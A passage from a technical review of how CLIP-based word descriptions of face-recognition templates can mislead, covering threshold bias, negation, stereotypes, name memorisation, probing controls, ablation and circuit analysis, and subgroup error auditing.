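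$$v\cdot t=\bar v\cdot\bar t+(v-\bar v)\cdot\bar t+\bar v\cdot(t-\bar t)+(v-\bar v)\cdot(t-\bar t)$$

With invented numbers, the two cosines could arise like this:

| Part of the cosine | "Eyeglasses" | "No eyeglasses" |
|---|---|---|
| Average photograph with average phrase | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| What this photograph adds for every phrase | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| What this phrase adds for every photograph | 0.02 | 0.00 |
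| What this phrase adds for this photograph | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.23 |

"Eyeglasses" has the higher total only because it fits every photograph in the collection slightly better. The part of the total that depends on the specific pairing of photograph and phrase is higher for "no eyeglasses".

Comparing opposed phrases cancels the baseline and whatever the photograph adds for every phrase, but not the general advantage one phrase has over the other. Centring the image and text vectors, as Rubab and colleagues do with translated templates, removes that advantage too. Only the last part of the sum remains, which the cosine then divides by the lengths of the centred vectors.

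Centring also removes the gap between CLIP's image vectors and text vectors, because both sets then have an average of zero. *Interpreting and Analyzing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2024) summarises two explanations for the gap. One is that pictures and text are inherently different. The other is that two untrained networks already place their outputs in different regions, and contrastive training keeps them apart.

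The new zero still depends on the collection. If 90% of the people in it wear glasses, the average image vector already reflects glasses. A score of zero then means that the photograph fits "eyeglasses" about as well as the average photograph, and the person may well be wearing glasses.

The demographic group of the person in a photograph can affect the photograph's cosine with every phrase. In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) compared synthetic faces with neutral phrases such as "a photo of a person". Faces of Asian women had significantly higher cosines than those of all the other groups, and faces of Black men had significantly lower ones. Ranking faces by their raw cosine with "eyeglasses" could therefore move Asian women up and Black men down, even if both groups wore glasses equally often. Hausladen and colleagues correct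 for this by subtracting each face's cosine with the neutral phrase from its cosine with the phrase of interest.

### Telling men from women by face and by eyes

An uncorrected threshold can cause large errors even when the image vectors contain the right information. In *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation*, Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested three CLIP models on 11,299 frontal photographs from Adience, a collection of smartphone pictures from Flickr. They used the whole face and close crops of the eyes, averaging the vectors for the left and right eye.

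They wrote ten pairs of phrases for faces, such as "a face photograph of a man" and "a face photograph of a woman", and ten for eyes, such as "a photograph of a male eye" and "a photograph of a female eye". A picture counted as male if its cosine with the male phrase was higher. They also averaged the text vectors of the ten phrases. With these averages, the best of the three models, ViT-L/14, gave the following accuracies:

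| Pictures | Method | Male | Female | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Threshold at zero | 97.6% | 93.7% | 95.5% |
| Faces | Fitted threshold | 95.6% | 96.1% | 95.9% |
| Eyes | Threshold at zero | 98.8% | 54.9% | 75.6% |
| Eyes | Fitted threshold | 82.5% | 87.6% | 85.3% |
| Eyes | Linear classifier on image vectors | 84.9% | 86.7% | 85.9% |

Zero was already close to the best threshold for whole faces, but the model labelled almost half of the pictures of female eyes as male. The weakest model, a ResNet-50, correctly labelled 99.0% of the male eyes but only 33.9% of the female ones.

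Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues then chose a new threshold for each phrase pair using other photographs with known labels. With ViT-L/14, this raised overall accuracy on eye crops by almost ten percentage points. A linear classifier trained on the image vectors, without any text, did only slightly better. The direction defined by the phrases was therefore good, but the original threshold was poor. In terms of the four parts, the male phrases had a general advantage with eye crops that they did not have with whole faces.

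Low resolution was not the main cause. Halving the resolution hardly changed the results, and whole faces reduced to a quarter of their size still gave better accuracy for women than full-size eye crops. Even with the fitted threshold, about 15% of the answers remain wrong because the scores of men and women overlap more for eyes than for faces.

The wording mattered most for women's eyes. Accuracy for men's eyes exceeded 95% with most phrases, but for women's eyes it was often below 60%, and below 30% for some phrases with the ResNet-50. No phrase was best for both sexes and all three models. Averaging the ten phrases gave steadier results, but accuracy fell between that of the best and worst individual phrases. On ImageNet, by contrast, Radford and colleagues found that averaging 80 sentences clearly raised accuracy.

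The same problem could affect SCOUT, which counts a photograph as showing a concept, such as baldness, if CLIP's confidence exceeds 0.5. That cut-off may not suit every concept, and it may fail for tight crops or decoded faces even if it works for ordinary photographs. The problem may also have contributed to the false attributes in CLIP-SMU's captions. But fitting a better threshold requires labelled examples, and one of the main reasons for using a text encoder is to avoid labelling.

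### What "no" does to a phrase

Opposed phrases work only if the text encoder gives them suitably different vectors. CLIP often fails to do this when the phrases differ by a word such as "no" or "not". Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues tested this in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) using NegBench, a collection of about 79,000 examples drawn from photographs, videos and medical images.

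In one task, a model has to pick the correct description of an image from four. Guessing gives 25% accuracy, and the best result among the five standard-sized CLIP models was 39%. On VOC2007, a collection of everyday photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description stated what the picture included, but only 3% of the time when it stated what was missing.

A score so far below chance suggests a systematic error. Suppose a picture shows a dog and no cat, and the options include "This image does not include a cat" and "This image does not include a dog". If "not" hardly affects the text vector, the model is effectively choosing between "cat" and "dog", so it picks the false sentence about the dog. Alhamoud and colleagues found that models often made this kind of mistake. They also encoded 24 positive and 24 negative sentences about each object, and CLIP's vectors for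 the two kinds overlapped.

"A person without eyeglasses" may therefore have nearly the same vector as "a person wearing eyeglasses". The small difference between the two vectors could still represent glasses, but it could also reflect the style of captions that contain "without". SCOUT's phrases for baldness avoid this problem because "thick hair" and "voluminous hair" describe the opposite of baldness without negating it. But English has no common positive term for a face without glasses, a scar or a hat.

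Larger versions of CLIP did no better in the multiple-choice test, and neither did the newer models SigLIP and AIMV2. Further training on suitable captions did help. Alhamoud and colleagues generated about 30 million captions that mention absent objects and continued CLIP's training on them. The table shows the results on COCO, another collection of everyday photographs. The search column gives the share of negated descriptions for which the right picture appeared among the first five:

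| Further training | Search with negation | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Same pictures, original captions | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| Captions with negation | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Captions with negation and multiple-choice training | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Further training on the original captions alone produced 6.5 of the 9.8 points of improvement in search, so most of that gain came from further training in general. The improvement in multiple choice did depend on negation, because training on the original captions made those results worse. The version with multiple-choice training was best at choosing between descriptions but lost much of the gain in search. These tests mostly concern objects, so they do not show how well the retrained models would handle "without eyeglasses" on a portrait.

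The problem is not limited to contrastive models. *NegVQA* (2025) reports significant limitations in how 20 vision-language models answered questions containing negation.

### What words mean in web captions

CLIP learned what words mean from online picture captions, and these meanings can differ from dictionary definitions. For example, "face" has a narrower meaning in CLIP. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) compared CLIP's text vector for "a face" with its vectors for several kinds of face. With ViT-L/14, the cosine similarity to "a face" was 0.915 for "a human face" and 0.869 for "an animal face". They attribute this difference to captions, where a face usually belongs to a person. A query for "a cartoon face" may therefore partly search for a human face, which could matter for the caricatures and comics that Rot and colleagues found among their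 photographs.

The associations are harder to notice when a word describes someone's character. Hausladen and colleagues studied such words with 18,000 synthetic pictures. An image generator produced 100 starting faces and turned each into six people, one man and one woman for each of three races (Asian, Black and White). The six were otherwise as similar as possible. Each person appeared in 30 versions that varied in age, smile, lighting or head angle. With these pictures, researchers can change one property while holding the others constant, which is rarely possible with photographs from the web.

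The phrases used adjectives from psychological research on first impressions, as in "a photo of a friendly person". Hausladen and colleagues subtracted each face's cosine with the neutral phrase from its cosines with these phrases, then measured how each change to the face affected the resulting scores. Smiling affected the scores more than age did. They also concluded that lighting matters as much as age, although their test only failed to find a clear difference between the two (*p* = 0.06).

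The effects depended on sex and race:

- **Age.** Scores for competence fell with age for White women and more steeply for Black women, but stayed roughly constant for men.
- **Smiling and competence.** Black women had the lowest competence scores of any group when they smiled least and the highest when they smiled most.
- **Smiling and untrustworthiness.** For men, smiling lowered the scores for a set of negative words that includes "dishonest". For Asian and Black women, it raised them.

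A photograph of a face does not show whether someone is competent, so no set of scores would be correct. The age patterns were much less clear in two collections of real photographs, probably because smiling and lighting also varied there. The study tested only one version of CLIP, and others may have different associations.

An alignment map can transfer these associations to a recogniser's templates, as it can with a word such as "professor". If "competent" scores fall as women age and the templates encode age and sex, a young woman's template might match "competent" better than an older woman's.

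"Attractive" could work in the same way. If people who caption pictures use the word mostly for young women with make-up, its text vector will point towards youth, make-up and being female. The word would then fit the templates of many people with those traits, whether or not anyone found them attractive. It would describe the template only indirectly, and a plain list of the traits would be more accurate.

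Even a factual word such as "young" can bring in a stereotype. Captions rarely give an age, and writers judge youth by context, so they may call a 35-year-old politician young but a gymnast of the same age old. CLIP's score for "young" may therefore reflect clothing, hairstyle and other signs of occupation as well as signs of age in the face.

### Recognising the person instead of describing the face

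CLIP's training captions also contain names. If CLIP recognises someone, its scores may reflect what captions usually mention about that person as well as what the photograph shows. A photograph of an actor famous for his beard might score highly for "beard" even if he is clean-shaven in it.

In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) tested whether CLIP learns to connect faces with names. They gave a model up to 30 photographs of a person and 1,000 possible names, and put each name into 21 templates such as "a photo of [name]". For each template, the name the model matched to the most photographs counted as its answer. If the answer was right for at least one template, they concluded that the person was in the training data.

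The first experiments used CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs. Among 144 actors who each appeared in the collection fewer than 300 times, the test correctly identified at least 69% on average as being in it. The test gave no false alarms for the people who were not in the collection, but there were only eight of them. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 20%, a test of eight people would give no false alarms about 17% of the time.

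Hintersdorf and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment. They added pictures of 100 actors to a collection of 2.8 million image-text pairs, left out 100 other actors and trained new models on the collection. When each added actor appeared in 75 pictures, the test identified over 95% of them and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the actors left out. It identified about two in three with ten pictures per person, and 24.9% for one model with a single picture.

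These experiments show that CLIP learns names, but they do not test whether it adds other facts about a person. There is some reason to expect that it does, since CLIP can evidently group a person with things people associate with him. Hintersdorf and colleagues describe earlier research that found a unit in CLIP that responds to pictures of Jesus, crosses and crowns of thorns.

Recognizing celebrities could also raise the scores of methods that describe templates, because the test photographs in CelebA and CFP show celebrities. If CLIP has learned that a certain actor is bald, it can give the right answer even when a hat covers his head. Rubab and colleagues found the right names for many translated templates, so the translation preserves information about identity. Descriptions of people who rarely appear online may be less accurate than the results for celebrities suggest.

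The risk also applies when CLIP grades edited faces. ViT-L/14, the CLIP model SCOUT uses as its grader, ranked the right person first more often than the other three CLIP models in Bhat and Jain's face search. The 2023 paper *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* proposes making such models unlearn the information that allows this kind of test to succeed. But removing a name would not necessarily remove the link between the same face and words such as "bald" or "actor".

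### Models trained on faces

A contrastive model trained only on faces might produce image vectors that represent features such as noses and eyebrows in more detail than CLIP's do. *General Facial Representation Learning in a Visual-Linguistic Manner* (2021) introduced FaRL, which was trained on 20 million image-text pairs from the web in which software had detected a face. However, its texts are still web captions, which the paper describes as not always accurate, so names and stereotypes can enter the model as they can with CLIP.

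In *15M Multimodal Facial Image-Text Dataset*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2024) trained FLIP on different captions, which they generated for 15 million cropped faces. A classifier first predicted 40 attributes for each face. The researchers kept only predictions with a probability above 0.85, and only faces with more than five such predictions. Grammar rules turned the attributes into short sentences, and a language model, Qwen-7B-Chat, rewrote these as natural text.

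This should reduce the problem of memorised names, because the captions describe attributes and not identities. It may also help with negation. One sample caption says that a man "does not have a beard or a receding hairline", something people seldom write under a photograph. Both advantages are predictions based on how Dai and colleagues made the captions, and would need testing with experiments like those of Hintersdorf and Alhamoud.

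Dai and colleagues report the best results at the time on two face-related tasks after training only a linear layer on top of FLIP's encoders, which is evidence that the encoders capture useful facial detail. The results don't show that FLIP's scores have a better zero point, because the added layer can correct a badly placed threshold. Replacing web captions also doesn't remove every bias, because FLIP learns any systematic mistakes of the attribute classifier. For example, if the classifier tends to label smiling women as young, the captions will repeat that error.

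FLIP's drawback is a much smaller vocabulary than CLIP's. Qwen can vary the wording of the 40 attributes, but it receives only text and cannot add details from the picture. FLIP's text encoder started from BERT, a language model trained on text alone, so it has some representation of a word such as "singing", but FLIP's training connects that word to faces only if the captions use it. SCOUT could search for "singing" because CLIP had learned from a far wider range of captions. For the 40 attributes that FLIP covers, researchers could use the same classifier's labels to train ordinary probes on the templates directly.

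## What evidence would show that a description is true of the model?

Words taken from CLIP need testing on the recogniser itself. Separate experiments can check whether the template contains the information a word describes, whether the match score depends on that information, and how the network computes it. Researchers first developed most of these experiments for language models.

### Has the probe learned the attribute or memorised the people?

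A powerful enough probe can learn almost any task from a vector that preserves the information in the input image. A large network trained on raw pixels will detect glasses, but that is not evidence about a face recogniser. For example, *Position: Age Estimation Models Do Not Process Biometric Data* (2026) describes training an added layer on frozen features from age estimators with ArcFace's loss, and treats the result as a new face recogniser. The new recogniser's accuracy shows what information the features contain, but it does not show what the age estimator computes.

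Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in all sentences, so "the" might always count as a verb. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

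| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task and memorises far better, so the linear probe's result is stronger evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0).

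A control task for faces would randomly assign each person a label, A or B, and use it for all their photographs. A linear probe can easily memorise these labels when each person's templates form a tight group. With 512 weights and a constant, the probe can split almost any set of up to 513 templates into any two groups, so it could probably learn random labels for all 500 celebrities in CFP.

The tests described earlier, which use new people, prevent this kind of memorisation, because nobody can predict the random label of someone who was not in the training data.

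*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but criticises the design of control tasks. A real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, while its control label never changes. A similar problem arises with faces, because a random label fixed for each person resembles "male", which stays the same across a person's photographs, more than "smiling", which does not. As an alternative to control tasks, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring a probe by how compactly the labels can be encoded using the vectors.

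Rubab and colleagues used a random matrix as a control for their alignment map, but the control does not show that training on identity made the information available. To test this, they would need to fit a map to templates from an untrained recogniser, which they did not do. If searches for "hat" still worked with that map, it would mean hats are easy to detect after almost any processing of the picture.

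### When "beard" only means "male"

New people and random maps do not protect against correlated attributes. Suppose that a collection has 100 men, 40 of them with beards, and 100 women without beards, and that the templates record only sex. Each bearded man forms a pair with each of the 160 people who have no beard. The score for "beard" ranks him above all 100 women and ties with the 60 beardless men. A tie counts as half, so the AUC is

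$$\frac{100\times 1+60\times 0.5}{160}=0.81$$

The templates contain no information about beards beyond what can be inferred from sex, but the AUC is high and would stay high on new people. Among the men alone, every pair ties and the AUC falls to 0.5.

In any collection with equal numbers of men and women, predicting a trait found only in men from sex alone gives an AUC of at least 0.75. CLIP-SMU scored an AUC of 0.82 for "moustache" on SwinFace's templates. That score would be much better evidence about moustaches if it stayed about as high when measured only on men.

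Such a test needs enough faces. With 40 bearded and 60 beardless men, an uninformative score would give an AUC between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of cases, so a result of 0.58 could be due to chance. Age could also explain a difference between the groups, and dividing the men by age makes the groups smaller. Researchers can instead pair each bearded man with a beardless man of similar age and appearance, or edit the beard out of the photograph, as Rot and colleagues did.

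### Removing an attribute to see whether it matters

To find out whether a model uses some information, one can delete it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, on the model's vectors.
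2. Remove the part of every vector that lies along the directions the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered vectors to the rest of the model and measure how its predictions change.

As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows three of the six properties, with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label in brackets:

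| Property | Probe accuracy | BERT before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could detect the starts of phrases in BERT, yet BERT predicted words just as well after Elazar and colleagues removed that information. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. But when they hid the words that BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing the starts of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. Across the six properties, they found no relation between probe accuracy and a property's importance to word prediction (*p* = 0.87), although six properties are too few to reveal a weak one.

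For a face recogniser, the behaviour to measure is the match score. Let two templates of length 1 have the score *s*, and let *p* and *q* be their values along the direction to be removed. Without that direction, the score becomes

$$s'=\frac{s-pq}{\sqrt{(1-p^2)(1-q^2)}}$$

Suppose a recogniser declares a match when two photographs score above 0.3. Two bearded strangers score 0.35, and both have a value of 0.3 along the beard direction. Removing that direction lowers their score to 0.29, so the false match disappears. Two photographs of one man, with values of 0.3 before he shaved and −0.1 after, score 0.28. Removing the direction raises their score to 0.33, so the recogniser now matches them. If a recogniser relies on beards, removing the beard direction should reduce both false matches between bearded men and false non-matches for men who have shaved, though an average over all pairs could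 hide both effects.

Removing one random direction changes a template much less than removing the beard direction does. A random direction in 512 dimensions accounts on average for only 0.2% of a template's squared length, while the beard direction in this example accounts for 9%. A fairer control would remove about 46 random directions, or one unrelated direction along which the templates vary as much as they do along the beard direction.

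Öztürk and colleagues use a privacy filter to remove information about gender from ArcFace templates, then measure matching. Comparing the result with that of an equally large random removal could test how much matching depends on gender.

Average effects can also hide differences between groups. *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (2025) reports that, in one test with a VGG-16 recogniser, covering 1% of a face photograph reduced template similarity by 0.080 for men and 0.116 for women. A single figure for how much a recogniser depends on glasses might likewise be wrong for both men and women.

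### Why correlated attributes are hard to separate

The effect of removing a direction is hard to interpret when attributes correlate. In the collection where templates record only sex, a probe for beards would find the sex direction, because sex is the best available predictor of beards. Removing that direction would change the match scores, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the recogniser uses beards. The random control would not reveal the mistake, because removing the sex direction changes the scores more than removing random directions does.

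Elazar and colleagues added a second control for this problem. After removing a property, they gave its true value back to the model and retrained the final word-prediction layer. For part of speech, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 97.3%, so losing that property could account for the damage. For grammatical relations between words, accuracy rose from 7.1% to only 73.8%, below the original 94.1%. The procedure had evidently removed other information too, as expected when it deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. This control cannot be applied directly to faces, because a match score has no trainable layer after the template.

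Removing a direction can also understate its effect, because another direction that carries overlapping information may remain. Suppose the average score between bearded strangers falls by 0.05 without the beard direction, by 0.06 without the sex direction and by 0.06 without both. Removing the beard direction has no further effect once the sex direction is gone, so the 0.05 could be due to either beards or sex. The experiment supports only a range of 0 to 0.05 for the effect of beards.

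Fitting the beard direction on men alone would narrow the range, because sex does not vary within that group. But a linear probe can still miss part of the information. In the earlier example, faces with glasses lie at +1 or −1 on an axis and the others lie at 0. A linear probe cannot detect glasses from that axis, so the procedure does not remove it. The axis still affects match scores, because it raises the score for two faces at +1 and lowers the score for a pair with one at +1 and the other at −1.

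### Following information through the layers

None of these tests shows how the information got into the template. Two recognisers could produce the same template for every test photograph even if one detects glasses from the edges of the frame and the other from reflections on the lenses. Any method that uses only the templates would describe both recognisers the same way, although they would respond differently to glasses with an anti-reflective coating.

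*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes between analysing features in neural networks generally, which describes a vector in isolation, and analysing circuits, which shows how components interact across layers to produce a behaviour. Todorov and colleagues present SCOUT as mechanistic interpretability, which they define as explaining a model by its internal components and circuits. But SCOUT's autoencoder receives only the finished template, so it does not explain the layers that computed that template.

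The usual tool for finding a circuit is activation patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes for language models. The method runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, then reruns it on one of them with a single internal value copied from the other. For a face recogniser, the inputs could be a photograph of a woman with glasses and an edited copy without them. Suppose they score 0.50 and 0.42 against another picture of her in glasses. If copying one unit's activation from the run without glasses into the run with glasses lowers the score to 0.44, that unit accounts for 0.06 of the 0.08 difference. A related method, path patching, changes only the signal from one component to another, to find the route the information takes.

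*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) counts an activation as part of a circuit if intervening on it changes the model's prediction. But almost any large disturbance may change something, so these experiments also need controls. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) tests attention heads, which pass information between parts of a picture, by replacing a head's output with its average over all pictures. It then compares the effect with that of replacing the outputs of random heads from the same layers, repeating the random draw ten times.

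If researchers use a sparse autoencoder inside the network, they also have to separate the effect of a feature from the autoencoder's own errors. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* sets out a design that encodes the classifier's last feature layer, sets one feature to zero, decodes the result and runs the rest of the network. One comparison run suppresses a random feature, and another suppresses none. Researchers would need a similar baseline for an autoencoder like SCOUT's, whose reconstructions miss about a third of each template.

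No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have traced an attribute through the layers of a face recogniser or identified a circuit in one. Todorov and colleagues likewise say that little work has explored mechanistic interpretability in biometrics. In earlier work, Diniz and Schwartz trained probes on hidden layers, but a probe shows only that the information is present in a layer.

Studies of related networks suggest that a network may compute information along the way that its final output no longer shows clearly. *AttriBE* (2026) examined transformers that recognise people by their bodies. The angle at which a person was turned sideways was clearest in the middle layers and faded towards the output, while body mass index became more prominent. In one model, the measure for the angle fell from about 0.75 to 0.4. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition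 Models* (2025) reports that, in general image models, a linear classifier could separate demographic groups well in all the central layers, but not at the input or output.

Such studies are lacking, although tools for them exist. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) released *Prisma*, software for patching and circuit analysis that covers more than 75 vision and video transformers. It comes with over 80 trained autoencoders, including some for every layer of CLIP. Two of the recognisers that Rubab and colleagues studied are vision transformers and might be adapted to work with it, but most face recognisers are convolutional networks.

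### Sparse features in networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a clear name for a sparse feature is evidence that the network learned it. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model then wrote an explanation for each of 100 sampled features, and the score measured how well the explanation predicted where the feature was active.

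In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained networks. The difference was larger in the smallest models. In another control, which gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores were near chance. Heap and colleagues suggest that language already has a sparse structure, which random networks may preserve or amplify.

In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, whereas later-layer features in random networks mostly kept responding to one or a few specific words. An average score for how easily people or models can name the features does not show this difference.

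In aligned face photographs, a baseball cap always appears in the same part of the picture, so a random network might produce a "cap" feature without any training on faces. Running SCOUT on both a trained and an untrained recogniser would show how much of the selectivity comes from training. Todorov and colleagues do not report this comparison.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used trained language models but restricted what the autoencoders could learn. In one version, each dictionary vector had to stay close to its random starting direction, with a cosine of at least 0.8. The restricted autoencoders scored about the same as fully trained ones on how easily their features could be explained (0.87 compared with 0.90), on probing (0.69 and 0.72) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 and 0.72). High scores on these measures are therefore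 weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses.

They also created artificial vectors from 3,200 known features to check the answers. When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200. SCOUT uses BatchTopK, and its reconstructions cover a similar share of each template. The TopK type, which FaceMINT included, recovered 99.9% of the features in this test, but only 43% when some features were much rarer than others. Real templates may be easier or harder than these vectors. SCOUT's feature for baldness picks out bald faces, but it may not be a unit that the recogniser uses.

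Better measures may help. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares features with labelled concepts in pictures of birds and everyday scenes, using vectors from CLIP and DINOv2. Its new scores fell sharply when the autoencoder was untrained or the activations were random, which shows that they can detect a useless autoencoder. Showing that they can also distinguish a trained vision network from a random one would take a different test, which Heap and colleagues ran on language models.

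### How the methods fare

The table compares the main methods on these tests. "Not reported" means that the study describes no such test, and a dash means only that no such test is known.

| Method | Random control | New people | Correlated attributes | Independent grader | Effect on match score | Inner layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-SMU (Manojlovska and colleagues) | — | Passed with SwinFace, weak with AdaFace | — | Partly: labels from FaceNet-based classifiers | Not reported | — |
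| Alignment map (Rubab and colleagues) | Passed | Passed on CelebA and CFP | Not reported | Passed for searches; CLIP graded attributes in generated faces | Not reported | Not reported |
| FaceMINT (Rot and colleagues) | — | — | Partly: edited photographs | Passed for 7 of 11 names | Partly: similarity before and after edits | — |
| SCOUT (Todorov and colleagues) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Failed: same CLIP model selects and grades | Tested: hardly any change in errors | Not reported |
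| Descriptor model (Yalavarthi and Ratha) | — | Passed for recognition, untested for descriptors | — | — | Built in | Built in, but names untested |

For the descriptor model, "built in" means its score must pass through the named layer. Doh and colleagues' method of hiding parts of the face is left out because it names only locations.

The easiest missing check is whether correlated attributes explain the search results. CelebA already has labels for whether each face is male and whether it is young, so researchers could repeat Rubab and colleagues' searches within each of the four resulting groups. If a search for "eyeglasses" still ranked faces with eyeglasses first among young women, neither sex nor that broad division by age could explain the result.

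### Does a description need a mechanism?

One can object that tests of inner layers set too high a standard. The match score is a known formula applied to two templates, and how the network produced them doesn't affect the result. An accurate account of what the templates contain and which parts raise the score therefore explains that comparison completely. A circuit through a hundred layers might also be too long to read, and a summary is useful because it leaves things out. Korznikov and colleagues' results lend this view some support, since the restricted autoencoders worked as well as the fully trained ones for editing the models' behaviour.

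The objection is sound for claims about particular templates. To support a summary such as "this template holds information about a beard", researchers need to test it on new people and control for correlated attributes, but they don't need to identify a circuit.

A summary of templates is less reliable for new kinds of photographs. For example, Rubab and colleagues' searches of ArcFace templates became much less accurate with a map fitted on another collection. For Fiumara's border kiosk, editing the glare out of the photograph could separate its effect from that of the shaved head without examining the network's internals. A study of the mechanism would add to this by finding which layer confuses the two and whether it would do the same with a shiny forehead or a wet face.

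## Which practical needs can these explanations meet?

How much evidence a description needs depends on who will use it. *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics* (Phillips and Przybocki, 2020), a NIST paper, describes four hypothetical people with an interest in a face match. A police officer deciding whether to question a suspect needs only brief support for the match. A detective building a case needs more, a jury needs to know how well the system performs in similar situations, and a convict preparing an appeal may want every detail.

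Their first two principles require a system to give a reason for each decision, in a form that its users understand. A system could meet both with false reasons. The third principle, explanation accuracy, therefore requires the explanation to describe how the system reached its decision. The fourth, knowledge limits, requires the system to flag cases it was not designed or tested for.

Phillips and Przybocki illustrate the accuracy principle with a classifier that correctly labels an object as a car. The explanation cites the object's size and four wheels, but the classifier relied on its resemblance to a car in the training set. The explanation is plausible and describes the car correctly, but it misstates how the classifier reached its decision. Similarly, both photographs in a match may show glasses even though the score depended on something else. The principle also requires an explanation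 of a wrong match to describe how the system went wrong.

### Finding groups with more errors

A developer auditing a recogniser for bias can start without any explanation, by comparing error rates between labelled groups such as women and men. Broad groups can hide problems that affect only some of their members, however, and nobody can label every combination of traits in advance. Serna (2025), in *Discovering Intersectional Bias via Directional Alignment in Face Recognition Embeddings*, introduces LatentAlign, which looks for such combinations in the templates:

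1. Link all templates whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.5, and use closely linked sets as starting groups.
2. Average the templates in a group to get a direction.
3. Add the template outside the group that has the highest cosine with this direction, then recalculate the direction.
4. Repeat until no remaining template reaches a set threshold.

The average gives each person equal weight:

$$\tilde v=\frac1C\sum_j\frac{e_j}{c_j}$$

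Here *e<sub>j</sub>* is a template, *c<sub>j</sub>* is the number of photographs in the group that show the same person, and *C* is the number of people. If a group has eight photographs of one woman and one photograph each of two others, a plain average would give the first woman 80% of the weight. This formula gives her a third, so the direction depends less on her identity and more on what the group shares.

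Serna tested four recognisers on RFW, a collection of about 40,000 photographs designed for measuring racial bias. The threshold for a match gave a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1% over the whole collection. The table compares four groups found by LatentAlign with groups that Serna selected using the corresponding attribute labels. Partial FC is the recogniser with the lowest error rates:

| Group | ArcFace, labels | ArcFace, LatentAlign | Partial FC, labels | Partial FC, LatentAlign |
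|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blonde white women | 1.5% | 5.2% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Young Indian women | 5.2% | 18.0% | 2.4% | 10.6% |
| Indian men with turbans | 15.2% | 21.5% | 6.4% | 8.1% |
| Chinese men with moustaches, in black-and-white photographs | 14.5% | 31.8% | 5.3% | 14.0% |

Across all four recognisers, the LatentAlign groups had 1.2 to 4.4 times the FMR of the labelled groups. Part of this difference arises because the method collects templates that lie close to a common direction, which raises the scores between different people. If every template in a group has a cosine of 0.6 with that direction, and the templates otherwise vary independently, two members will score 0.36 on average. New people who fit the same description would not be selected this way, so they might have a lower FMR.

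The labelled groups do not have this problem, since the labels came from the photographs, but their false match rates are still high. ArcFace wrongly matched 15.2% of the pairs of different Indian men with turbans, about 27 times the rate in a random sample (0.57%). Some of that gap is unrelated to turbans, because many random pairs differ in sex or race and are easy to tell apart. Comparing these men with other Indian men of similar age would give a better estimate of the effect of turbans.

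Once developers know that a direction corresponds to Chinese men with moustaches in black-and-white photographs, they can photograph new people who fit the description and measure the FMR again. They can also convert colour photographs of the same men to black and white to see whether the missing colour raises the match scores. Without these tests, they know only that the attributes accompany errors. Serna acknowledges that the method cannot separate attributes from lighting, pose or resolution. To choose a remedy, developers need evidence that the match score depends on the named attribute.

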